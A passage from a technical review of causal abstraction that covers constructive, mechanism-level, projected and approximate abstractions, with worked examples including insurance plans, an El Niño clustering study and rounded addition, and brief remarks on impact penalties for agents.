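Lorenz and Tull reach a similar result by reversing the direction of translation. Their downward abstraction translates a question about the macro-model, such as "what happens if somebody sets G₁?" (with the value left open), into a question about the micro-model, here "what happens if somebody sets votes 1 to 33?" The two models must then agree for every way of filling in the 33 votes. An upward abstraction translates a specific micro-intervention into a specific macro-intervention, if there is a corresponding one.

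Exact transformations are upward abstractions, and Lorenz and Tull prove that constructive abstractions are equivalent to downward abstractions for questions about setting variables. Each constructive abstraction also yields an upward one, because we can fill in particular values on both sides. Lorenz and Tull argue that the downward direction is more fundamental. It also avoids awkward cases such as fixing W₁ alone, because no question about the mean of the W's maps to that intervention.

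An impact penalty needs the upward direction, though, because it starts from an action the agent might take. An agent acting on a detailed world has no reason to act on whole groups at a time. Under the repaired definition, the macro-model does not cover an action that fixes only W₁. This is better than wrongly treating the action as doing nothing, but someone still has to decide how to penalize it.

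### Does strong abstraction imply constructive abstraction?

Beckers and Halpern conjectured that every strong abstraction is constructive, perhaps given "a few minor technical conditions", which they did not specify. If this were true, separate groups would follow from being able to intervene freely on the macro-model, rather than having to be assumed.

In *Learning Causal Abstractions of Linear Structural Causal Models*, Massidda, Magliacane and Bacciu (2024) prove that two macro-variables can't depend on the same micro-variable. They assume that every equation in both models is linear, that τ is linear, and that effects along different causal paths never cancel exactly.

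To see why, suppose that Y₁ = X₁ + X₂ and Y₂ = X₂ + X₃, which share X₂. The macro-model has no causal cycles, so at least one of Y₁ and Y₂ doesn't affect the other; say Y₁ doesn't affect Y₂. Then fixing Y₁ should leave Y₂ unchanged. But the only way to fix Y₁ is to fix both X₁ and X₂, and fixing X₂ generally changes Y₂. This contradicts the macro-model, so the overlap is impossible. The argument uses only interventions that set a macro-variable, so it doesn't matter how we treat partial interventions like fixing W₁ alone.

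In *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, Englberger and Dhami (2025) say that they have examples of strong abstractions that are not constructive. In the simplest, the two macro-variables correspond to perpendicular directions tilted relative to the micro-variables, such as X₁ + X₂ and X₁ − X₂. This would be a counterexample if we could intervene on the sum while leaving the difference free, but Beckers and Halpern allow only interventions that set micro-variables. Fixing X₁ at 0 forces the sum to be minus the difference, and fixing both X₁ and X₂ determines both macro-variables. No intervention sets the sum alone, so the abstraction is not strong in Beckers and Halpern's sense and does not refute the original conjecture. The example is still relevant to neural networks, in which many researchers think that concepts correspond to directions rather than single neurons.

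A nonlinear counterexample is more convincing. In *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, Wentworth doubted the conjecture because the values of some variables can determine how other variables interact. Wentworth's first example was a fluid of colliding particles, where the particles' positions determine which of them collide. Wentworth later withdrew this example because the fluid model turned out not to be a τ-abstraction. The replacement was a model in which one variable scrambles the others.

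In a small version of this, two dials each control a signal. Each signal is 0 or 1 and equals its dial's setting unless noise flips it. A switch S decides which screen shows which signal. If S is 0, screen A shows signal 1 and screen B shows signal 2, and if S is 1, the signals are swapped. The micro-variables are the dials, the switch and the screens. The macro-variables are the dials and the two signals. The map τ recovers each signal by using S to select the screen that shows it.

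We can check that this is a strong abstraction:

- Setting only the switch changes what the screens show but leaves both signals as they were. Its counterpart is "do nothing", which is correct.
- Setting S to 0 and screen A to 1 has the counterpart "set signal 1 to 1". Screen B still shows signal 2, which hasn't changed.
- Setting only screen A has no counterpart, because without knowing S we can't say which signal it affects.

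The remaining cases work the same way. But both signals depend on S, A and B, so they do not have separate groups, and the abstraction is not constructive.

Beckers and Halpern call a macro-model a constructive abstraction if some τ makes it one, so the scrambled model could still qualify under a different τ. Wentworth doubted that another τ would work, but had no proof. In the version with dials, no other τ works. Only the screens have causes within the micro-model, so a new τ would have to take one signal from a group containing screen A and the other from a group containing screen B. In the macro-model, each dial always affects its own signal and never the other, but in the micro-model, the switch determines whether each dial affects screen A and whether it affects screen B. Regrouping the dials and the switch doesn't remove this dependence.

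So the conjecture holds for linear models but fails without some extra condition. That condition must exclude variables that determine which quantity another variable carries. These variables are common (a memory address in a computer is one), so the restriction is not minor. A modeller who needs separate groups should check for such variables directly.

### Dropping variables, merging variables and merging values

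Constructive abstraction is easier to check in steps. Geiger and colleagues prove that every way of assigning groups of micro-variables to macro-variables is a combination of three operations. Marginalization drops some variables. A variable merge combines each group into a single variable whose value is the list of the old values, so it loses no information about the state. A value merge then treats some of a variable's values as the same.

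They illustrate this with a small neural network that computes the maximum of two positive numbers X₁ and X₂. Its hidden units use the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0:

Y₁ = ReLU(X₁ − X₂)
Y₂ = ReLU(X₂ − X₁)
Y₃ = ReLU(X₁ + X₂)
Z = ½(Y₁ + Y₂ + Y₃)

If the inputs are 5 and 3, the hidden units are 2, 0 and 8, and the output is 5. In general, Y₁ + Y₂ is the difference between the two numbers, and adding it to their sum gives twice the larger number.

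We first drop Y₃, which always equals X₁ + X₂, by substituting that sum into the last equation to get Z = ½(Y₁ + Y₂ + X₁ + X₂). Next we merge Y₁ and Y₂ into one variable, Y*, whose value is a pair of numbers. With inputs 5 and 3, Y* is (2, 0). Both steps are exact, although after the merge we can no longer set Y₁ alone.

The value merge reduces Y* to a single bit that records which input is larger. Geiger and colleagues set the bit to 1 if Y₁ ≥ 0, but ReLU never gives a negative number, so this test is always passed. The test should be Y₁ > 0. With this correction, the final model is

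Y* = 1 if X₁ > X₂, otherwise Y* = 0
Z = X₁ if Y* = 1, otherwise Z = X₂

A person might find a maximum this way, by comparing the two numbers and choosing the larger. It gives the right output for every pair of inputs, but it fails if we intervene on Y*. Suppose we keep the inputs at 5 and 3 and set the pair (Y₁, Y₂) to (5, 0), its value when the inputs are 8 and 3. The bit is still 1, so the final model predicts an output of 5, but the network gives ½(5 + 0 + 8) = 6.5.

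Setting the pair to (0, 2) changes the bit to 0, so the final model predicts that the network will output the second number, 3. The network still outputs 5 because it uses only the sum of Y₁ and Y₂. So the network computes the maximum without comparing the inputs and then selecting one, and the final model is not a constructive abstraction if interventions on Y* count.

Reducing the pair to the sum D = Y₁ + Y₂ instead would be exact, because Z = ½(D + X₁ + X₂) whichever pair produced D. Unlike the bit, D merges only pairs that have the same effect on the output.

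### What the causal graph determines

Researchers also simplify causal models by working only with the graph, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first appears in the equation for the second. To build a cluster DAG (directed acyclic graph, meaning that the arrows form no cycles), the modeller puts every variable into a group and draws an arrow from one group to another if any member of the first has an arrow to a member of the second. The modeller doesn't need to know the equations. Schooltink and Zennaro (2024) ask how such graphs relate to definitions that use functions like τ in *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions*.

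Their main result is a correspondence between cluster DAGs and abstractions that merge variables but never values. If such an abstraction keeps every micro-variable and agrees with the micro-model under all interventions on groups, its graph must be the cluster DAG. Conversely, every cluster DAG is the graph of some macro-model that agrees with the micro-model. Their definition of abstraction specifies separate maps for variables and values, and they prove it equivalent to constructive τ-abstraction if every micro-state arises in some context.

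Having to keep every variable is a serious limitation. In one of their examples, smoking and air pollution both leave tar in the lungs, and tar contributes to both lung cancer and shortness of breath. Even if nobody can measure the tar, a cluster DAG has to group it with another variable. If we group tar with smoking, we can't intervene on smoking without also setting the tar. If we group it with lung cancer, the graph has an arrow from that group to shortness of breath, which makes it look as if cancer causes shortness of breath.

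Schooltink and Zennaro therefore define partial cluster DAGs, in which the modeller can leave variables out. Leaving out tar gives an arrow from each of the two causes to each of the two diseases. It also gives a two-headed arrow between the diseases, because they still share a source of variation, as ice-cream sales and swimmers did after we dropped the weather. Their correspondence extends to these graphs if we assume faithfulness, meaning that variables are statistically independent only where the graph implies it.

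Once we merge values, the graph alone no longer determines which arrows the coarse model needs, because some may become unnecessary. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from philosophy in which a pigeon pecks at anything red. If the choice of paint determines only whether the target is crimson or scarlet, merging these shades into "red" removes the arrow from paint to colour.

In the linear case, Massidda and colleagues show that the macro-model has an arrow from Y₁ to Y₂ if and only if every micro-variable that Y₁ summarizes affects some micro-variable that Y₂ summarizes, either directly or through variables that τ ignores. If only some of the variables in Y₁'s group do, no linear abstraction with these groups exists. This is why the abstraction failed when we changed one entry of the averaging matrix so that its columns summed to 2, 2 and 0. The third cause no longer affected either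 of the Z's but the other two did, so their mean could not summarize all three. The test is easy to apply because it doesn't require the strengths of the effects, but passing it doesn't guarantee that an abstraction exists. If the columns had summed to 2, 2 and 1, every cause would have affected the Z's, but unequally, so the mean would still have failed.

### Matching one mechanism at a time

Constructive abstraction compares what two models predict after an intervention. Lorenz and Tull define a stricter condition, mechanism-level abstraction, which compares the models' parts. Each equation of the macro-model must correspond to a particular piece of the micro-model. Feeding values into that piece and then summarizing its output with τ must give the same result as summarizing the values first and then applying the macro-equation.

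The election passes this test. The equation for G₁ corresponds to the equations of voters 1 to 33. We can use the advertisements and each voter's own outside factors to work out how each of them votes, and then count the votes. Or we can put the advertisements and the combined outside factors directly into the equation for G₁. Both give the same number. Likewise, the macro-equation for the winner corresponds to the micro-equation that adds up all 99 votes.

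Lorenz and Tull prove that a constructive abstraction has this property exactly when its grouping of the micro-variables meets certain conditions. Englberger and Dhami's work suggests what these conditions involve. Their definition also requires agreement equation by equation, and according to Lorenz and Tull it amounts to mechanism-level abstraction once one error is corrected. Englberger and Dhami show that the graphs compatible with their definition are those we can reach by merging variables and by deleting variables with arrows to at most one other variable, so we can't delete a common cause.

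The tar example shows why. If we delete tar, the equations for lung cancer and shortness of breath must both include the process by which tar builds up, so they no longer correspond to separate pieces of the micro-model. If tar builds up partly at random, the two conditions also share that randomness. Englberger and Dhami can handle this case by keeping the common cause as an unobserved variable, which has the same effect as the two-headed arrow in a partial cluster DAG.

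The difference matters if part of the system changes. If the voters in group 1 become more responsive to advertising, we have to replace only the equation for G₁ in the election model. But if we have dropped tar from the model and a new treatment clears tar from the lungs, the equations for both diseases become wrong at once, and the macro-model doesn't show that they share a cause that can be changed. Lorenz and Tull leave open how often the abstractions people use meet the stricter condition.

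## When one coarse intervention can be carried out in many fine-grained ways

A value merge is safe only if the merged values have the same effects. In the network that computes a maximum, the sum of Y₁ and Y₂ passed this test and the bit failed it. Xia and Bareinboim call the general requirement the abstract invariance condition. Suppose τ summarizes each group of micro-variables separately, and write F_k(v, u) for the values that group k's equations produce in context u when their inputs come from the micro-state v. The condition is

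if τ(v) = τ(v′), then τ_k(F_k(v, u)) = τ_k(F_k(v′, u)) for every group k and every context u

A macro-equation takes only macro-values and outside factors as inputs. If v and v′ have the same macro-values but lead to different macro-results, the equation would have to give two outputs for the same input.

In *Neural Causal Abstractions*, Xia and Bareinboim use calories as an example. Carbohydrate and protein have 4 calories per gram and fat has 9, so a dish of 90 grams of carbohydrate and a dish of 40 grams of fat each have 360 calories. Calories can replace the three nutrients in a model of body mass only if those two dishes have the same effect on body mass.

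### Cheap insurance plans

Xia and Bareinboim's example of a failure has two insurance companies, three plans, and claims that are either approved or refused. Each company serves half the customers.

| | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | cheap | cheap | expensive |
| Share of company 1's customers | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Share of company 2's customers | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Probability that a claim is approved | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

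A data scientist who records only whether a plan is cheap or expensive merges plans 1 and 2 into the cheap category. The effect of giving somebody a cheap plan is then undefined, because the approval rate is 0.9 under plan 1 and 0.1 under plan 2. If the outside factors for the different plans are independent, 82% of claims would be decided differently under the two plans.

Spirtes and Scheines described this problem in 2004, using total cholesterol as their example of an ambiguous manipulation. The abstract invariance condition rules out this ambiguity, at least for the effects that the macro-model includes, but it is hard to check. Xia and Bareinboim point out that researchers rarely know the true micro-equations, and that any method that compresses data will violate the condition if it discards a detail that affects downstream variables.

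Some ambiguity is also unavoidable. Jørgensen and colleagues give the example of cataract surgery, which different doctors perform at different times of day with slightly different equipment. "Perform the surgery" is a usable intervention only because we expect most of these differences not to matter much.

### Grouping by equal effects

One response is to choose macro-variables that satisfy the requirement from the start. Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues (2016), in *Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning*, do this for a system with one detailed cause X and one detailed effect Y. They put two values of X in the same group exactly when setting X to either one gives the same distribution over Y:

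x₁ and x₂ belong together if P(y | set X to x₁) = P(y | set X to x₂) for every y

The groups are the values of the macro-cause. They form the coarsest grouping of X that keeps all the information about X's effects on Y. For the insurance plans, this grouping would ignore price. It would merge plans 1 and 3, since both have an approval rate of 0.9, and keep plan 2 separate.

The rule compares distributions, so it is weaker than the abstract invariance condition, which compares outcomes within each context. If the plans' outside factors are independent, switching a customer from plan 3 to plan 1 leaves the approval rate at 0.9 but changes the decision on 18% of claims. An impact penalty that compares outcomes within a context would miss those changes if it used the merged variable.

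Chalupka and colleagues group the effects in a similar way. They put two values of Y in the same group if the two are equally likely whatever value X is set to. This is reasonable for describing how X influences Y, but it ignores how much the outcomes matter. If a rash and a stroke were equally likely at every dose of a drug, they would go in the same group.

In both cases the equalities have to hold exactly, and for arbitrary probabilities they almost never do. Chalupka and colleagues accept this, but think that scientists who use macro-variables assume the equalities hold at least approximately in their field.

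The definition also refers to interventions, while most data come from undisturbed systems. With such data, we can instead group values of X that predict the same distribution over Y. In earlier work, some of the same researchers proved that the causal groups are almost always unions of these predictive groups. Grouping by prediction may therefore separate values that have the same effect, but it will almost never merge values with different effects. An experimenter can then test one value from each predictive group and merge the groups with the same effect.

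### The El Niño study

Normally, winds from the east push warm surface water across the Pacific towards Asia, and cold water rises off South America. During El Niño these winds weaken and the eastern Pacific warms. La Niña is the opposite, with unusually cold water in the east. The US weather agency NOAA defines El Niño as a three-month average temperature more than 0.5°C above normal in one rectangle of ocean. Chalupka and colleagues wanted to know whether El Niño would emerge from wind and temperature data without this definition.

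The data cover the band within 10 degrees of the equator from 1979 to 2014. They came from a climate model fitted to all available measurements, which fills in places and times that nobody observed. The data, smoothed over weekly windows, consisted of 13,140 maps of east–west wind and 13,140 matching maps of sea surface temperature, each a grid of 9 by 55 points.

Estimating the full distribution of temperature maps for every wind map would be hopeless, so the method takes a shortcut:

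1. Train a neural network to predict the temperature map from the wind map. With enough data, its prediction approaches the average temperature map for that wind.
2. Sort the wind maps into four groups with similar predictions.
3. For each temperature map, measure how close it is to its near neighbours among the maps that occurred with each wind group. A short distance means that such maps are common with that kind of wind. This gives four numbers per temperature map.
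4. Sort the temperature maps into four groups with similar sets of numbers.

The researchers then named the groups by looking at the average map in each. The probabilities of the four temperature states given each wind state were:

| Wind state | Cold | La Niña | Warm | El Niño |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| easterly along the equator | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| westerly along the equator | 0 | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
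| easterly north of the equator | about 1/10 | 1/4 | about 2/3 | 0 |
| easterly south of the equator | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |

The names fit the conventional definitions well. About 75% of the maps in the El Niño group showed temperatures more than 0.5°C above normal in NOAA's rectangle, and about 85% of those in the La Niña group showed temperatures more than 0.5°C below. El Niño appeared only with unusually westerly wind along the equator, as climate scientists would expect.

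Two comparisons suggest that Chalupka and colleagues' method isolated El Niño and La Niña because it used the relation between wind and temperature. K-means, a standard method that groups maps by how similar they look, did not easily isolate them this well, even with up to 16 groups. When the researchers shuffled the data so that each wind map was paired with a temperature map from a random time, all four wind groups had almost the same distribution of temperatures, and no temperature group contained a large share of El Niño or La Niña maps.

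The causal part of the result is weaker. Nobody intervened on the wind, and the theorem about data gathered without intervention covers only systems without feedback. Here there is feedback, because sea temperature also affects wind by changing air pressure. The method also compares only average temperature maps, and two winds could have the same average map but different distributions of maps. The researchers suggest setting the winds in a detailed climate simulation to see whether El Niño follows.

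If all the wind maps in a group have the same effect on sea temperature, it doesn't matter for sea temperature who chooses among them, or why. Two maps in the same group might still have very different effects on shipping.

### Giving each implementation a probability

*Approximate Causal Abstraction* keeps the ambiguous macro-variable and adds information about how people usually set it. For example, someone could in principle heat a room to an average of 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but in practice the heater's fan circulates the air and the temperature ends up fairly even.

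An intervention distribution expresses this knowledge. For each macro-intervention j, it gives the probability P(i | j) that someone carrying out j does so through micro-intervention i. This probability is positive for every i that the intervention map sends to j, and zero for all others. To judge the macro-model, we average its error over contexts and implementations for each macro-intervention, then take the largest average. Without the distribution, we would have to take the largest error over implementations too.

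The worst error can be much larger than the average error. Suppose the macro-model predicts 70°F at your desk whenever the room is set to 70°F. The fan works 99 times in 100, and the prediction is right. When the fan fails, the desk is at 40°F. The worst error is 30 degrees, while the average error is 0.3 degrees.

An average is appropriate if the implementation comes from a process that isn't aimed at any particular outcome, such as a fan occasionally breaking. It is misleading if an agent picks the implementation, particularly if it picks the worst one. P(i | j) also has to be the same in every context. "Give the customer a cheap plan" would have to mean the same mix of plans at both insurance companies, such as half plan 1 and half plan 2, with an approval rate of 0.5. But the companies don't choose plans this way, and most agents consider the situation before deciding how to act.

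### Projected abstractions

Xia and Bareinboim let the mix depend on the circumstances. Their projected abstraction keeps part of a micro-variable in the macro-model and moves the rest into the outside factors. For the insurance plans, the construction goes as follows:

1. Split the plan into two pieces of information, its price (cheap or expensive) and, for cheap plans, which of the two it is.
2. Keep the price as the macro-variable, and treat the other piece as an outside factor.
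3. Give this factor the probabilities that it has in the undisturbed system at each company. Among customers with cheap plans, 80% have plan 1 at company 1, but only 20% do at company 2.
4. Let the macro-equation for approval take both pieces as inputs, work out which plan the customer has, and apply the original equation.

Setting the price to "cheap" is a hard intervention on the macro-model. It becomes a soft intervention on the micro-model, where plan 1 or plan 2 is drawn at random with the company's usual frequencies. The approval rate is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 at company 1 and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 at company 2.

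Xia and Bareinboim prove that a macro-model built this way agrees with the micro-model on every interventional and counterfactual question about the macro-variables. The agreement depends on defining "set the price to cheap" as this particular random draw. The paper acknowledges that other draws would also produce projected abstractions, and those would give different answers.

The coarse model also needs a new arrow in its graph. In the micro-model, the company affects approval only through the plan. Once we record only the price, the company still carries information about which cheap plan a customer has, so there must be an arrow from company to approval. A cluster DAG doesn't have this arrow and wrongly implies that the effect of a cheap plan is the same at both companies. Xia and Bareinboim give three rules for repairing the graph. If merging has discarded relevant detail about X, and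 X affects Y, then:

- If Z affects X, add an arrow from Z to Y.
- If Z and X share an unobserved cause, add two-headed arrows between Z and Y and between X and Y.
- If X also affects Z, add a two-headed arrow between Z and Y, because the discarded detail now makes them vary together.

We apply the rules until they add nothing new. The repaired graph then expresses exactly the constraints that the coarse variables must satisfy.

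This matters for researchers who have data but don't know the micro-equations. Xia and Bareinboim prove that the repaired graph and the available data determine the answer to a question about the micro-model exactly when standard causal methods can answer its coarse version. In the insurance case, we weight each company's approval rate for cheap plans by its share of customers, which gives 0.5 × 0.74 + 0.5 × 0.26 = 0.5. The paper gives 0.596 because it uses weights of 0.7 and 0.3, even though its model splits customers equally.

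Xia and Bareinboim tested the theory on coloured images of handwritten digits. In the first experiment, the digit influences the image, the image determines a colour label, and the abstraction keeps only whether the image is light or dark. They trained three neural causal models to estimate how the shade affects the label for a given digit. The model with the repaired graph became more accurate with more data and had a lower error than the model that used the full images. The third model, which used the ordinary cluster DAG, never estimated this effect correctly.

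In the second experiment, models generated images of coloured digits. Digit and colour are correlated in the data, so 0s tend to be red and 5s cyan. If we select images that show a 0, they are mostly red. If we intervene to make the digit 0, the images should have all colours. If we ask what images of a 5 would have looked like with a 0 instead, the 0s should be cyan. An earlier method by the same researchers handled all three cases reasonably well when it compressed each image to 16 numbers but failed with a single bit. With projected sampling, which draws the discarded detail at random from its learned distribution, a single bit was enough.

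The random draw reproduces what usually accompanies a coarse value, so the predictions assume that whoever implements the intervention chooses as people did in the data, given the same circumstances. If an agent at company 1 moves everyone to plan 2, the approval rate will be 0.1, not the predicted 0.74.

### Which actions count as interventions?

The data scientist could reply that this agent didn't just set the price to "cheap" but also interfered with which cheap plan people got, so it carried out a different intervention and the forecast of 0.74 still stands. This reply is sometimes fair, but if the data scientist can give it whenever a forecast fails, no experiment can refute the model.

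Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a dialogue. Omar has two correlated quantities, A and B, and Sofia is sure that A causes B. She tells him to set B to 5 and predicts that A will keep its usual distribution. Omar does something that makes B equal 5, but A becomes 1. Sofia objects that he must have intervened on A as well. He keeps trying until B is 5 and A has its usual distribution, and she declares her theory confirmed. But she would have accepted only an action with that result, so the test would have confirmed her theory even if B caused A.

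It is surprisingly hard to avoid this circularity. Jørgensen and colleagues consider four reasonable rules for deciding which actions count as which interventions:

- If an action has exactly the results that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- No action counts as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions are on the modeller's list.
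- An action that creates statistical dependencies that the causal graph forbids doesn't count as any intervention.

They prove that anyone who follows all four rules is in Sofia's position. Suppose an action counts as intervention d, but its results differ from the model's prediction for d. The results must fit the graph by the last rule, so some other intervention b, which may replace every equation in the model, predicts them exactly. If we add b to the list, the action counts as b by the first rule and still counts as d by the third, which contradicts the second. So an action can count as d only if the prediction for d comes true.

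A modeller who wants a testable model must give up at least one rule. They can drop the first and accept only interventions that cut a variable off from its usual causes, or drop the second and count any action that gives a variable the right values as an intervention on it, even if the action also changes other things. Either choice allows an experiment to refute a model of total cholesterol. In the paper's stylized version, raising LDL by one unit raises total cholesterol by one unit and the heart-disease score by 2, while the model based on the total predicts that the score will rise by ½.

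But these standards can also reject sensible models. Under the second option, a single available action that changes two variables at once may be enough to refute a model. I think the real difficulty is that a loose standard rules out no model that fits the undisturbed data, while a strict one can rule out all but a few coarse models if agents have many actions available.

Jørgensen and colleagues also consider a compromise, in which only the simplest way of carrying out an intervention counts. In their example, positions 1, 2 and 3 are on the left and 4, 5 and 6 are on the right. Positions 1, 3 and 5 give a reward of +1, and the others give −1. People initially choose a position at random, so a coarse model that only distinguishes left from right predicts that going left earns +1 with probability 2/3. If the simplest way to go left is to choose evenly among the three positions, the prediction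 is correct. If the simplest way is to take the fewest steps, everyone goes to position 2, which takes two steps to reach instead of three, and gets −1. The model is therefore valid if people don't care where on the left they stand, but not if they want to save effort.

This question also affects the definitions of abstraction. The intervention map translates micro-interventions into macro-interventions, but it doesn't specify which real actions are micro-interventions. If we use a still finer model to answer that, the same question arises for that model. Jørgensen and colleagues call this an infinite regress and propose to stop it by stating directly which actions count as interventions on the macro-variables.

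Developers might try to make a language model more honest by training it on human ratings or on a set of written principles. No convention settles whether these are two ways of carrying out one intervention or two different interventions. The regress from coarse interventions to finer ones does stop inside a neural network, because the computer runs the network's equations directly. Overwriting a neuron's activation is therefore an intervention on that neuron and needs no further interpretation.

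## Approximate abstraction: measuring how wrong the coarse model is

A macro-model can fail every exact definition and still be useful. The ideal gas law is slightly wrong about every real gas, but engineers rely on it where they know the errors are small. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern extend the theory to such models by measuring how far apart the results of the two routes from a micro-intervention to a macro-state are, instead of requiring them to agree.

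### The worst-case error

Measuring the error requires a distance d_H between macro-states, which the modeller chooses. A researcher comparing predictions about people might give errors about height a large weight and errors about gender zero weight. This may suit the researcher's purpose, but a macro-model can then have zero error and still be wrong about gender. If the distance gives every variable a nonzero weight, the error is zero exactly when M_H is a τ-abstraction of M_L.

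For a given distance, the error is

min over τ_U of [ max over u and i of d_H( τ(M_L(u, i)), M_H(τ_U(u), ω_τ(i)) ) ]

Inside the brackets, we fix a translation τ_U of micro-contexts into macro-contexts and find the largest distance between the true coarse outcome and the macro-model's forecast across all contexts and allowed interventions. We then choose the τ_U that minimizes this distance. If the minimum is at most α, M_H is an approximate abstraction of M_L with abstraction error α.

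The minimum assumes that whoever uses the macro-model starts from the best macro-context. Someone who misjudges the context can be wrong by more than α.

The definition also implies a minimum error for any macro-model that violates the abstract invariance condition. Suppose two micro-interventions have the same macro-counterpart, but in some context they lead to coarse outcomes a distance D apart. The macro-model makes a single forecast for both, so by the triangle inequality the forecast is at least D/2 away from one of them, whatever the macro-equations are. In the insurance example, some customers would have a claim approved under plan 1 and refused under plan 2, so any forecast for "a cheap plan" is wrong for one of the plans. To avoid this error, the data scientist would have to use a finer τ or allow fewer interventions.

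### Average errors and tail probabilities

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern also define two measures that are more lenient, for models with probabilities. Both still use the worst allowed intervention. The expected error averages the distance over contexts. The tail measure is the probability that the distance is at least some threshold β, which is useful if small errors don't matter.

Suppose a delivery van can take the main road or a side road. The main road takes 30 minutes, or 90 on the one day in ten when there is an accident. The side road always takes 35. A macro-model that ignores the route predicts 30 minutes every time.

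| Measure | Main road | Side road | Error of the macro-model |
|---|---|---|---|
| worst case, in minutes | 60 | 5 | 60 |
| average over days, in minutes | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| probability of an error of 20 minutes or more | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

If the expected error is α, the probability of an error of at least β is at most α/β, which here is 6/20 = 0.3. A small probability of large errors doesn't limit the expected error in the same way. If accidents delayed the van by ten hours instead of one, the probability of an error of at least β would still be 0.1, but the expected error would be 60 minutes.

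All three measures compare outcomes within each context, so they are stricter than comparing distributions. The alarm model with the missing arrow predicts the same alarm state for causing a disaster and for preventing one, so in every context it is wrong about one of the two. If a wrong alarm state counts as a distance of 1, the expected error is at least 1/2, even though the distributions match. This contradicts the claim in Proposition 4.5 of the paper that the expected error is zero exactly when the distributions match. Zero error implies matching distributions, but the converse is false.

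Researchers previously compared causal models mostly by their graphs. The structural Hamming distance counts the pairs of variables for which two graphs disagree about the arrow. The structural intervention distance counts the pairs for which intervening on one variable gives different distributions for the other. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern object that these counts don't measure how large a difference is and miss differences that appear only when someone intervenes on several variables together. They also want to compare models with different variables, as abstraction requires.

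### Adding rounded numbers

Geiger and colleagues give a general recipe for measures of this kind. The modeller chooses a distance between macro-states, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic such as the mean or the maximum. The error is that statistic applied to the distances under interventions drawn from the distribution. The modeller then sets a cutoff for acceptable error.

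In their example, a micro-model adds two whole numbers, and a macro-model adds the same numbers rounded down to multiples of ten. The map τ rounds down both inputs and the output in the same way. With inputs 27 and 15, the true sum is 42, which τ rounds to 40, but the macro-model computes 20 + 10 = 30. With 21 and 15, the true sum is 36, which τ rounds to 30, and the macro-model also computes 20 + 10 = 30.

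The macro-model's answer is too low by 10 when the last digits add up to 10 or more, and correct otherwise. Of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, 45 add up to 10 or more (one pair starts with 1, two start with 2, and so on up to nine that start with 9). If all pairs are equally likely, the mean error is 0.45 × 10 = 4.5. The worst-case error is 10 and the median is 0, so the model can look perfect or quite poor depending on the statistic used.

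Over many additions with evenly spread last digits, the macro-model will be 4.5 too low on average. The error in any single addition is always 0 or 10, so the mean is little help in predicting it. The mean also depends on the distribution of last digits. If the numbers are prices that all end in 9, every addition of two prices is wrong by 10.

The worst-case figure supports a claim about every pair of numbers, including pairs that someone picks because the macro-model gets them wrong, but it doesn't measure how often errors occur.

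The difference between the two figures grows with the number of inputs. If we add n numbers, the mean error is 4.5(n − 1), because rounding the inputs loses 4.5n on average and rounding the true total loses 4.5. For ten numbers, the mean error is 40.5 and the worst case is 90. For example, an agent that makes ten $9 purchases has spent $90, but a ledger that rounds each purchase down to the nearest $10 shows a total of $0.

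Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern's expected error would be 10 here, because it averages only over contexts and this model has no outside factors. Getting 4.5 from their definitions requires adding an intervention distribution, which specifies how likely each last digit is given the rounded inputs. The "average error" in two papers may therefore be an average over different things.

### How errors combine

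Scientists often combine abstraction with approximation. To derive the ideal gas law, a physicist can approximate molecules as frictionless balls that collide elastically, then abstract their kinetic energies into a temperature.

If we abstract a model first and then approximate the result, the approximation's error bound carries over unchanged. Suppose M_H is a τ-abstraction of M_L, and a simpler macro-model's forecasts always lie within α of M_H's. Since M_H's forecasts equal the true coarse outcomes, the simpler model's abstraction error is at most α. This is Proposition 5.1 of *Approximate Causal Abstraction*.

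Proposition 5.2 covers the physicist's order. Let M′_L be the real system and M_L a simplified version whose outcomes always lie within α of the real ones. Let M_H be an exact abstraction of M_L. Here α is a distance between micro-states, and τ can stretch it. As a description of the real system, M_H has an error of at most kα, where

k = max over u and i of d_H( τ(M′_L(u, i)), τ(M_L(u, i)) ) / d_L( M′_L(u, i), M_L(u, i) )

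and d_L is the distance between micro-states. So k is the largest factor by which τ stretches the gap between the real outcome and the simplified one.

Suppose a simplified model gets each of 100 readings right to within 0.1, and d_L is the largest error in any reading. The mean of the readings is also right to within 0.1, so k is at most 1. Their sum can be wrong by 10, so k can be as large as 100. Thresholds are worse because a small error can flip the output. If a digital circuit treats voltages above 2.5 as 1 and lower ones as 0, a simulation that gives 2.49 volts instead of 2.51 changes the bit from 1 to 0. k is therefore at least 1/0.02 = 50, and would have to be larger for two voltages closer together on either side of the threshold.

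The constant k limits how much τ stretches distances, but not how much it shrinks them. An impact penalty fails if τ shrinks a large micro-difference to a small macro-difference.

Errors also build up when modellers abstract repeatedly, as *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* discusses. Suppose model B abstracts model A with error α, and model C abstracts B with error β. We can compare C's forecast with the true outcome in A by using B's forecast as an intermediate point. The step from A to B contributes at most kα, where k is now the stretching factor of the map from B to C, and the step from B to C contributes at most β. By the triangle inequality, the total error is at most kα + β.

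*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) proves a version for average errors that doesn't need k. It measures distance by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Applying the same function to two distributions never increases their total variation distance, so k is at most 1 and the errors add. The result also requires the interventions used to test each step to have matching frequencies.

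Total variation ignores how far apart two outcomes are. If the true temperature is certain to be 20°C, a forecast of 21°C with certainty has the same error as a forecast of 80°C with certainty. Squared error distinguishes the two forecasts, but unlike with total variation, the combined error of several steps can exceed the sum of their individual errors. If two steps are each wrong by 1 in the same direction, their squared errors sum to 2, while the combined squared error is 4.

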